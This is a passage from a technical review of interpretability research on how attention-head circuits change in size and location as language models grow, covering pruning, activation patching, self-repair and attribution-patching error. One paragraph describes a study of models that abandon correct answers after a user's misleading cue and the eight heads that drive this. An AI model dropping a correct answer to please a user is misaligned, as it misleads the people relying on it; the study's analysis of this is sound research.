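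Poor performance also doesn't prove that the heads for a task are missing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dog cat dog", where the model had to complete a new group by repeating its first word. With one example in the prompt, the model was right 17% of the time. Wessel then patched in the outputs that the relevant heads produce when the prompt has ten examples, and accuracy rose to 88%. The heads were already working with one example, but too weakly to determine the answer. Chinchilla 7B might likewise contain parts of the letter-matching circuit, though the published experiments don't test this.

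### Removing heads from OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, asked how many attention heads a large model can do without. They studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta that has 64 layers with 72 heads each, or 4,608 heads in total. They tested it on 14 tasks covering science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt.

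Testing 4,608 heads one by one would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated each head's importance from gradients:

importance = average of |head output × gradient of the loss|

This is close to attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. Like the edge ranking in EAP-IG, it ignores the sign of the effect, so heads that push the model towards a wrong answer can also rank high.

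Bansal and colleagues then set heads to zero, starting with the least important. This reverses the order used for heads-to-80%, so it shows how many heads can be removed before the model fails. They removed 10% of the heads (about 460) at a time and retested the model after each step. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone, leaving roughly 1,380.

The effect varied between tasks. On two of them, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose after the researchers removed 70% of the heads. The full model already did poorly on another task, MultiRC, so its accuracy there could not fall much.

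The MLPs were much harder to spare. Without examples in the prompt, the model could lose about 20% of them before average accuracy fell, and with examples only about 10%. The researchers also removed heads and MLPs together:

| Examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

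The tasks probably require fewer than the remaining 30% of heads. Bansal and colleagues call their approach greedy and cite evidence that such methods underestimate how much of a model can be removed. They scored the heads only once, so the ranking doesn't reflect how a head's importance changes as others are removed. On the reading task ReCoRD, the model did better when 70% of its heads were removed in an order averaged over all tasks than in the order computed for ReCoRD itself, so ReCoRD's own ranking had not identified the best heads to keep.

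How much attention a model can lose depends heavily on what researchers remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removed 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 attention layers (68%) but kept the MLPs. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell to 33%, close to chance. This doesn't show that smaller models need a larger share of their heads, because the test removed whole layers and ranked them by how much they attend to the first token, not by their importance to the tasks.

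### Heads shared between tasks

Many of the same heads were important for different tasks in OPT-66B, and the importance rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks. The joint removals in the table used one ranking averaged across tasks, so a single set of about 1,380 heads could support all 14 tasks with a modest loss.

Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at ReCoRD and two commonsense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, 71% were also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% for Winogrande, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Yet the ranking of all heads for ReCoRD had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ranking for each of the other two tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an overlap of 71% would produce a correlation of about 0.37 even if heads were ordered randomly within the top 30% and within the bottom 70%.

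The researchers also removed heads using one task's ranking and tested the model on another task. For these three tasks, this had little effect until half the heads were gone. Removing 70% of heads using ReCoRD's ranking caused a sharp drop in performance on COPA and Winogrande when the prompt had no examples, but no drop when it had five. So without examples, those tasks need some heads that rank low for ReCoRD.

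The averaged ranking worked almost as well as the task-specific ranking on MathQA, which was not one of the 14 tasks, but less well on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. Some of the shared heads therefore seem to be useful for many tasks.

Heads with a strong induction pattern also tended to remain after pruning. When Bansal and colleagues removed the 20% of heads that mattered least, the model kept most of its total induction score, which began to fall steeply only after they had removed 40%. They took this as a sign that induction heads support more complex learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt later found that much of the apparent importance of induction heads comes from their overlap with function vector heads, which makes that interpretation less certain.

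### Why one study finds 32 heads and the other about 1,400

| | Chinchilla 70B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in total | 5,120 | 4,608 |
| Heads counted | 32 (0.6%) | about 1,380 (30%) |
| Behaviour | Giving the letter of the right answer | 14 complete tasks |
| Replacement for a head's output | Its output on another question | Zero |
| Stages counted | Mostly the last | All |
| Other heads during the test | Keep running | Set to zero |

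Both prompts in the Chinchilla test are English multiple-choice questions, so patching misses heads that perform the same general function in both runs. Zeroing a head removes that general function as well.

The OPT ranking uses a gradient that includes a head's effect through all later layers, so a head that only passes information to other heads can still score highly. Such a head would score near zero in the Chinchilla analysis, which measures only what a head adds directly to the output.

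Suppose a hypothetical model uses 900 heads to process the text, 150 to work out the answer and 30 to output the answer's letter. The Chinchilla method would find about 30 heads and the OPT method would find all 1,080, and both counts would be correct.

Zeroing a head also removes its average output, which later layers may rely on, so some of the 1,380 heads could carry no information about the task. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving all the other heads running, so they never tested whether the 32 heads could work without the others.

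### Later head-level studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 examine individual heads in models of this size. Besides the work on function vectors and filter heads in 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the main example is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 3 70B on the word patterns that Wessel later used. The model was right 95% of the time with two examples in the prompt.

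Yang and colleagues include the early stages that the Chinchilla count leaves out. Heads in early layers identify each word's role in the pattern, such as "first word" or "second word". Heads in middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in later layers then find the word with that role in the current group and copy it. Yang and colleagues found these heads by patching between prompts that follow different rules and between prompts that follow the same rule with the words swapped. They describe the heads as a relatively sparse selection but focus on their roles rather than a total. They analyzed attention patterns in the top ten heads of each type, a cutoff they chose.

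Wessel found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. In Gemma 2-2B, 29 of 208 heads (14%) had a statistically significant effect when the prompt contained ten examples. Applying the same test to Llama 3 70B, which has about 25 times as many heads in total, would show whether the number of such heads is higher there, although the two models come from different families.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer after a misleading cue, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B." In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, restoring eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of these changes, while restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. The difference between the two Qwen models fits the idea that larger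 models divide a job among more heads, but it is only one comparison. Gupta and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, but only its answers, not its individual heads.

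## Where a circuit sits as models grow

As models grow, a circuit can stay the same size but change location. It may use heads in a different layer or act at a different word in the text. Different heads may also take over the same role. A head's number in one model doesn't identify the matching head in another, because each model starts training from its own random values. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes solve IOI with the same kinds of heads, but that doesn't show where those heads are in each model.

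A circuit's location matters because researchers use it to decide where to search. If the circuit has moved to another layer, a search confined to the old layer will miss it. If the computation has moved to another word, patching at the original word may have no effect even though the circuit is intact.

### Patching one layer at a time

Researchers often locate a circuit by patching the whole residual stream at one token position, one layer at a time. Suppose the clean prompt is "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:" and the corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers. The information that determines the answer starts at the digits and must reach the final position, where the model produces "Yes" or "No". A researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces the residual stream at the final position after a given layer with its value from the clean run, and measures how much this restores the clean answer.

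If the recovery is 0 after layer 15, 0.1 after layer 20 and 0.9 after layer 25 (invented numbers), most of the information arrives in layers 21 to 25. Patching at the digits gives roughly the opposite curve, working well in early layers and no longer working once attention heads have copied the needed information to later positions.

The curve for the final position always ends at 1 because the residual stream there fully determines the next token, so only the point where the curve rises is informative. To find out what moved the information, researchers patch only the attention output or the MLP output of one layer. An attention patch covers all the heads in the layer, so it can show which layer matters but not how many heads are involved.

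### Pythia's top IOI heads

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, the head whose removal does most damage to IOI is in a later layer in each larger Pythia model. As a share of the model's depth, it moves the other way:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the top IOI head | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |

The layer number shows how many processing steps come before the head, and it doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Fractional depth is more useful for guessing where to look in the next model, though it works for only one of the two size increases here. The 1.4B model's depth of 0.50 correctly predicts layer 16 in the 6.9B model, but the 160M model's depth of 0.67 predicts layer 16 in the 1.4B model, where the head is in layer 12.

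The fall from 0.67 to 0.50 is weak evidence of a trend. In a 12-layer model, each layer is 0.08 of the depth, so the fall equals two layers. The ranking used only 20 sentences, and in Pythia-160M the top head accounted for 37% of the logit difference (0.108 of 0.290), so another sample might have put a different head first. The three top heads may not have the same role, since the study didn't classify them. In Qwen2.5, the top IOI head moves from the last layer to layer 0, where it may just support basic processing of the input, as discussed earlier.

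### Temporal preference in nine Qwen3 variants

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They studied how a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their main model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with 36 layers. The attention output of layer 24 (depth 0.67) had the largest effect of any attention layer.

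They then repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 variants with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 has only five sizes in this range, so some variants share a size. For each layer, they measured recovery for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output:

- Recovery from the residual stream passed 50% at a depth of about 0.65–0.70 in every model and reached 100% by 0.8.
- Recovery from attention peaked at a depth of 0.6–0.7 in every model.
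- Recovery from MLPs stayed below 0.4 and was spread over the middle and late layers without a clear peak.

The same curves spread over layers 15 to 35 and no longer lined up when Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted them by layer number. For this task, fractional depth is therefore a good guide within the Qwen3 family. A depth of 0.6–0.7 means layers 17 to 19 in a 28-layer model and layers 22 to 25 in a 36-layer one.

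The attention peak changed much more in height than in location. The best single layer recovered about 0.86–0.92 of the difference in the smallest models (0.6B and 1.7B) but only 0.18–0.30 in the 4B to 14B models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the circuit becomes more distributed as models grow.

Having more layers could explain part of this drop. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36. If the larger model spread the same work evenly over proportionally more layers, each layer's share would fall by 22%, from about 0.9 to 0.7, but the measured drop is much larger.

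The prompts are a more serious problem. Recovery is the shift in logit difference caused by a patch, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that this gap approaches zero in small models that can't tell the two prompts apart. If the gap is 0.1 in a small model, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.09 gives a recovery of 0.9. In a larger model with a gap of 4, a shift of 1 gives a recovery of 0.25, though the shift is about eleven times as large. The researchers used the same prompts for every model, did not remove those that a given model failed to distinguish, and did not report the gap for each model. They consider the location of the peaks more reliable than their height.

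Most of the drop also occurs between the 1.7B and 4B models, where the number of layers changes and the warning about small gaps no longer applies. Separating these explanations requires repeating the test on prompts that each model handles correctly.

If the drop is real, spare copies of the same mechanism probably didn't cause it, because restoring any one copy would keep recovery high. A low peak is more consistent with several layers that each contribute part of the answer or have to work together. It wouldn't show that the circuit has more heads, because the circuit could be spread over more layers with fewer heads in each.

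### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Number comparison avoids the problem of models that can't do the task. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and kept only models that were right at least 98% of the time. They swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompts and patched one head at a time at the final position:

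| Model | Layers | Top head | Fractional depth | Recovery, top head | Recovery, second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

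In all four Qwen models, the top head is at a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.67, the same region as the attention peak for temporal preference. The larger of the two Qwen2.5 models has fewer layers, and its top head is in layer 18, six layers earlier than in the 3B model but at nearly the same relative depth. The circuit's layer therefore follows the number of layers rather than the number of parameters.

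The heads also seem to have the same function. In each Qwen model, Bhardia and colleagues compared the residual stream just before and after the top head's layer. They used principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions along which they vary most. The vectors for prompts with the answer "Yes" and those for prompts with the answer "No" overlapped before the layer and separated after it. They conclude that these heads create the "greater than" signal rather than pass on an existing one, but the plots show only the two main directions, so a weaker signal could already have been present in another direction.

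Path patching suggests that the top heads depend on heads in earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds 24.5 and 24.7, and in Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 feeds 17.1 and 17.11. In both models, a head slightly past the middle feeds two heads a few layers later. Bhardia and colleagues say that all the Qwen models share this structure, but the evidence is much weaker for Qwen3-4B. It has one leading head instead of two, and none of the connections they list for it has an effect above 0.02. The strongest connections into the top heads of the other two models have effects of 0.15 and 0.25.

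In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" and "No" prompts already separate around layer 13 (relative depth 0.41), and in Gemma-2-9B they partly separate around layer 18 (0.43). Both points are well before the layer of the model's top head, so the top heads in these models seem to strengthen a signal that other components created.

Bhardia and colleagues also argue that no small group of heads stands out in Gemma or Llama. That is true of Gemma, whose top two heads score 0.08 and 0.07. But Llama's top head scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's and has a larger lead over the second head. The early separation is better evidence that Llama works differently.

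These results also partly test whether computation spreads over more layers as models grow. Among the ten highest-scoring heads, those in the top head's layer have scores that sum to 0.82 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.42 in Qwen3-4B. For Qwen2.5, the sum falls from 0.68 in the 3B model to 0.42 in the 7B. Both models in each pair solve the task almost perfectly, so a vanishing gap between clean and corrupted runs can't explain these drops. Having more layers can't explain the Qwen2.5 drop either, since the larger model has fewer. The results support the idea that the leading layer contributes less in larger models, but the drops (about half in Qwen3 and just over a third in Qwen2.5) are smaller than the drop for temporal preference, which was at least 65%. The sums only approximate the layer's contribution because the effects of separate heads needn't add up and heads below the top ten are missing.

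### Sentence structure in Pythia and Gemma 3

Circuits do not always stay at the same fractional depth as models grow. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" fills a role left empty later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". They swapped "who" and "that" between prompts and patched each component to measure how much the next-word prediction shifted.

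In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, most of the effect at the final word came from heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, at relative depths of 0.44 to 0.56. The same heads were responsible in all seven sentence types tested, including "It was the man that the boss scared" and questions beginning with "who", and in 20 natural sentences from a collection of English texts.

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the test on Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B and on Gemma 3 1B and 12B. In each model, the different sentence types still shared a mechanism confined to a small region. The models with more layers processed the dependency in earlier layers. Kumon and Yanaka don't specify whether "earlier" means a lower layer number or a smaller fraction of the model's depth, but the fraction falls either way, because a lower layer number in a deeper model is also a smaller fraction of its depth. The attention peak for temporal preference,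 by contrast, stayed at the same fraction of depth.

One possible reason is that a task needs a certain number of processing steps, however deep the model is. Linking "who" to a missing object may take only a few layers, and a deeper model can do it by the same layer. Choosing an answer may instead happen at a fairly constant distance from the output, measured as a fraction of the model's depth. None of these studies tested this explanation.

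Like the Qwen2.5 comparison, the Pythia results suggest that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. The 2.8B and 6.9B models, which differ only in width, gave similar patching results, though this is only one pair of models.

Kumon and Yanaka checked whether the three heads in Pythia-1B matter outside the patching test by multiplying the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 and testing the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences improved or was already close to its maximum. Accuracy also improved in several other categories, such as agreement between a subject and a distant verb, so the heads may track sentence structure in general.

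A circuit's location can also vary within one model. Kumon and Yanaka studied words such as "any", which are natural after "No student has liked" but not after "The student has liked". They tested eight contexts that allow such words, including negation, conditionals, questions and superlatives, and found no common mechanism. With negation, for example, the information reached the final word in earlier layers than in other contexts. Comparing negation in a small model with questions in a large one could therefore make a difference between sentences look like an effect of scale.

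### From the rhyming word to the line break

The circuits described so far differ in layer but not in token position. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a change of position in one large model. They asked models to complete a rhyming couplet from its first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright." The model needs the sound of "fright" about eight tokens later, when it chooses the last word of the second line. It can attend to "fright" at that point, or first copy the information to another position, such as the line break, and use it from there.

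The study covered 14 models: six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B), four of Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and four of Llama 3 (1B to 70B). To test what information is present at the line break, Ma and Rui first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyming word from the residual stream at one position. Higher probe accuracy means that the position encodes the coming rhyme more clearly.

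As models grew, probes at the line break became more accurate relative to probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest accuracy gap across layers rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result reflects the need to rhyme.

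A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The line break may attend to the last word and copy its contents without later positions using them. Ma and Rui therefore patched the residual stream at each position with its value from a prompt that ended in another word, for example "fear" instead of "fright". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the new word.

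In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in early layers but abruptly lost its effect around layer 30, just before the middle of the model. Patching the line break became effective at about the same point, and its success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48–78%). From around layer 30, the model mainly relies on the copy at the line break.

No other model made this switch. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once, the results for the largest models were:

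| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The line-break rate was at most 7% in the remaining ten models. The results for the smallest Qwen3 models aren't very informative, since even patching the last word rarely worked (1% in the 0.6B model and 15% in the 1.7B). These models may not rhyme reliably enough for patching to locate the information.

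The confidence interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Completions from the same pair are not independent tests, and at layer 33 the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with a method that used much more data. For ten rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference between the residual streams of prompts with each sound and added it to new prompts. The switch appeared again in Gemma-3-27B, with success rates of 85–95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40, and was again absent from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

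Size alone can't be the cause, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger than Gemma-3-27B and don't switch. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the switch either. Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma models also keep them separate, and they don't switch. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. They note that earlier work at Anthropic found a similar move to the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Gemma-3-27B may not be unique.

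An independent study supports the result for Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a small number of active features, most of which have a recognisable meaning. In the larger models, features for the rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line. The model writes most of the second line without them. Then features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

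When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these rhyme features and strengthened the features for another sound, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This fits the patching results if the features that matter are mainly on the last word, not the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the model prepares for the rhyme by choosing earlier words that lead up to it. They took the second lines the model had written while the features were altered, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them with the features still altered. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it did with the original lines, so the new lines were not noticeably better suited to that rhyme. Ma and Rui call the line break in Gemma-3-27B a planning site, but they measured only which rhyme the model produced. Whether that model also shapes the rest of the line around the rhyme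 is still untested.

### The five heads behind the switch

Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They first patched heads one at a time at the line break in layers 27 to 45. No single head had a measurable effect, so ranking heads by their individual effects would not have identified any.

Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, then patched the top k together. The top three heads had attention of 0.95 to 0.99, but patching only those three had almost no effect. Patching the top five raised the success rate to 46%. That is 73% of their reference rate, the 63% they got by replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer.

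The outputs used in this test came from a full run of the other prompt and could contain information from elsewhere in the first line. Ma and Rui therefore isolated the route from the last word through the heads to the line break, using path patching in two steps:

1. Run the original prompt with only the residual stream at the last word replaced, and save each head's output at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again, unaltered except for the saved outputs of the chosen heads.

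Doing this for five heads raised the success rate to 57%, or 90% of the reference. Random sets of heads and heads chosen for their attention to the comma had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs at the line break. The five heads are 28.14, 28.15, 28.29, 30.4 and 30.5, all within a span of three layers.

Fewer than five heads may be enough. The effect appeared only after Ma and Rui added the fourth and fifth heads, 30.5 and 28.29, which attend less to the last word than the first three do. They don't report patching these two without the others. Since no head worked alone, the smallest sufficient set within the five could have two to five heads. The results for larger sets don't settle the number either. Under path patching, the rate was 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen, so the extra heads interfered with the effect.

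The sudden jump may also be partly due to how Ma and Rui measured success. A completion counts only if its last word rhymes with the new word, so three heads could each make that rhyme more likely and still appear to have no effect together. Measuring the probability of the new rhyme would show whether each head adds to the effect or the heads only work as a group.

The head result also depends more heavily on the five pairs of prompts than the switch does, because Ma and Rui did not repeat it with the larger set of rhymes. They tried several values of k on the same pairs and highlighted the best one, which tends to inflate the 57% figure somewhat. They acknowledge that the 90% estimate is very uncertain and that other rhymes may use different heads. Their tests only insert information through these heads. Disabling all five heads would show whether Gemma-3-27B needs them to rhyme or can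 still get the sound directly from the last word.

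## How redundancy and measurement error change the count

Most of the head counts so far assume that the damage from removing a head shows how much the head contributes. This assumption fails when other parts of the model make up for the loss, or when researchers estimate the damage instead of measuring it. These errors would matter less for comparing models of different sizes if they were equally large in every model, but there is some evidence that both change with model size.

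### Self-repair

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.8. Other components must have made up the remaining 1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this gap:

self-repair = change in output − change in the head's direct effect = −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2

The direct effect, as in the Chinchilla study, is the amount a head itself adds to the answer's score. A study that removes heads one at a time and keeps those whose removal lowers the score by at least 1.0 would miss this head because it has a backup, but would include a head that adds only 1.1 and has none.

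Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They found self-repair extremely difficult to summarise in one number because of this variation. They observed it in models of many sizes but did not establish whether it grows or shrinks with size.

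Some self-repair happens because later components were cancelling part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Another cause is the normalisation step that also lowered Drori's circuit sizes. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and this step amplifies what remains. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the new scaling makes everything 2% larger. The score becomes (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently.

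Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalisation, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. How often this amplification occurs also depends on the type of ablation. Removing one head in Pythia-160M triggered it on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

They argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it seems, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still rank near the top after losing part of their measured effect. The heads at risk of being missed are those near the cut-off, which is a bigger problem for counting because those heads determine the total. Counts of induction heads may be more reliable than counts of name movers, since Rushing and Nanda noticed, without testing it systematically, that induction and previous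 token heads don't seem to be self-repaired.

### Repair in Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair at six sizes of Pythia. They wanted to know why compressing a model, by storing its weights less precisely or removing parts of it, sometimes does little harm. They used IOI and removed the heads that contribute most to the right name, which they call retrieval heads. They then split the result into parts that add up exactly:

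loss at the output = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

- The deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads.
- Release comes from copy suppression heads, which subtract less when the model's prediction of the name weakens.
- Backup is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute.
- Normalisation is the effect of the rescaling described above.

For Pythia-410M, this gives 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067. After losing heads that had contributed about 0.8 logits, the model preferred the right name slightly more than before. For Pythia-12B, it gives 0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 ≈ 0.58, so most of the loss showed up in the output.

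| Model | Deficit | Loss at the output | Share of deficit repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. Repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than decline steadily. The number of heads also jumps from 384 to 1,024 between those sizes, so the cause could be the layout rather than the number of parameters. Between models with the same layout, repair falls only slightly from 410M to 1.4B and by 14 percentage points from 2.8B to 6.9B.

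Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first overshoot, favoring the right name too strongly in the middle layers, and then rely on copy suppression to correct it. In Pythia-410M, copy suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in normal operation, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the smaller model has more suppression to release. But release was close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads did nearly all the repair. The overshoot appears when the researchers compare the right name with the wrong one, but not when they compare it with the average of all other words.

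The split between release and backup is also less certain than the total, because the researchers counted exactly two copy suppression heads in every model. If larger models have more than two such heads, release from the others is counted as backup.

Larger models still have protective backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the main backup heads in Pythia-12B from adjusting, the loss grew by 0.30, though all the remaining heads had offset only 0.07. They suggest that some heads reduce the loss while others increase it, so the changes partly cancel, but they haven't tested this.

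They also tested two forms of compression. Storing the retrieval heads' weights in 4 bits gave a similar trend. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

For pruning, they set half of the heads to zero, sparing the copy suppression heads. The "unlucky" selections were the three, out of up to 200,000 random ones, that removed the most top-ten retrieval heads. With these, repair fell as models grew but stayed positive, while with ordinary random selections it was around zero with no clear trend. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary selections damage retrieval less and so leave less to repair. The loss of potential backup heads can't explain it alone, because both kinds of selection remove half the heads.

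### What a fall in repair would do to head counts

If repair weakens as models grow, two common ways of counting heads would err in opposite directions. Suppose every head in a circuit contributes 0.4 to a logit difference of 4, in both a small model and a large one. Repair restores 60% of any loss in the small model and 30% in the large one, however many heads are missing.

| | Small model | Large model |
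|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one head | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Does the head pass a cut-off of 0.2? | No | Yes |
| Heads to remove for 80% damage (a loss of 3.2) | 20 | 12 |

The heads contribute the same amount in the small model and the large model. Yet removing heads one at a time finds no circuit in the small model and a complete one in the large model, so the circuit seems to grow with size. Measured by heads-to-80%, the task instead seems to depend on fewer heads in the large model.

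Weaker repair in the larger model could explain why Gao and Gao found more reader heads in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-4B, since they removed heads one at a time. No one has measured repair in those models with this method. Repair probably doesn't explain why heads-to-80% on IOI falls from 5 heads in Pythia-160M to 2 in Pythia-1.4B, since Gupta and colleagues found nearly complete repair at 1.4B.

Comparing the result with the removal of random heads doesn't correct the problem. The pruning tests suggest that repair changes with model size when important heads are pruned but not when the pruning is random, so the comparison would also change with model size.

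### Missed heads in attribution patching

Patching every component takes much longer in large models because there are more components to test and each test takes longer. Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads, so testing each one at every position of a 1,024-token prompt takes about 5.2 million runs for a single pair of prompts. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure for its neurons at 2.7 billion. Each run also takes roughly 600 times as much compute as a run of GPT-2 small, judging by the number of parameters. Researchers are therefore more likely to use estimates such as attribution patching in large models, and errors in those estimates could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

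Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching gives a low score to a component that matters.

In the first case, attention is saturated. A token's share of attention levels off as it approaches 100%, so a small change in its match score has almost no effect. Suppose a token has a score of 6 relative to the others, which gives it 99.8% of a head's attention. In the corrupted prompt, its score falls to −2 and its attention to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. Attribution patching multiplies the score change of 8 by the slope at the original score, about 0.0025, so it predicts a drop of only 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

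The corrected method recomputes the attention with the swapped query or key, which gives the true 88-point change, and uses the gradient only for what happens after that. Doing this for all the queries and keys together adds less compute than two forward passes.

In the second case, a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to the answer directly but causes later components to subtract 0.95, for a total effect of 0.05. If the method overestimates the subtraction by 5%, it gets 0.9975, so the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Self-repair creates this situation because later components offset most of the head's direct effect.

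To correct this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. When they block the gradient through the layer that does the subtraction, the head's direct effect becomes visible.

The paper tests the method on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, measuring how many runs it takes to find the components with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching did better than every alternative tested, and the corrections improved it further. In Pythia-12B, only a small minority of components remained hard to find. The second correction helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

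The first problem affects head counts less if they use only the heads' outputs, because the missed components were mainly queries and keys. Nanda also found the approximation decent for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream. The problem affects edge counts more, since many edges lead into queries and keys. The averaged gradients in EAP-IG should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

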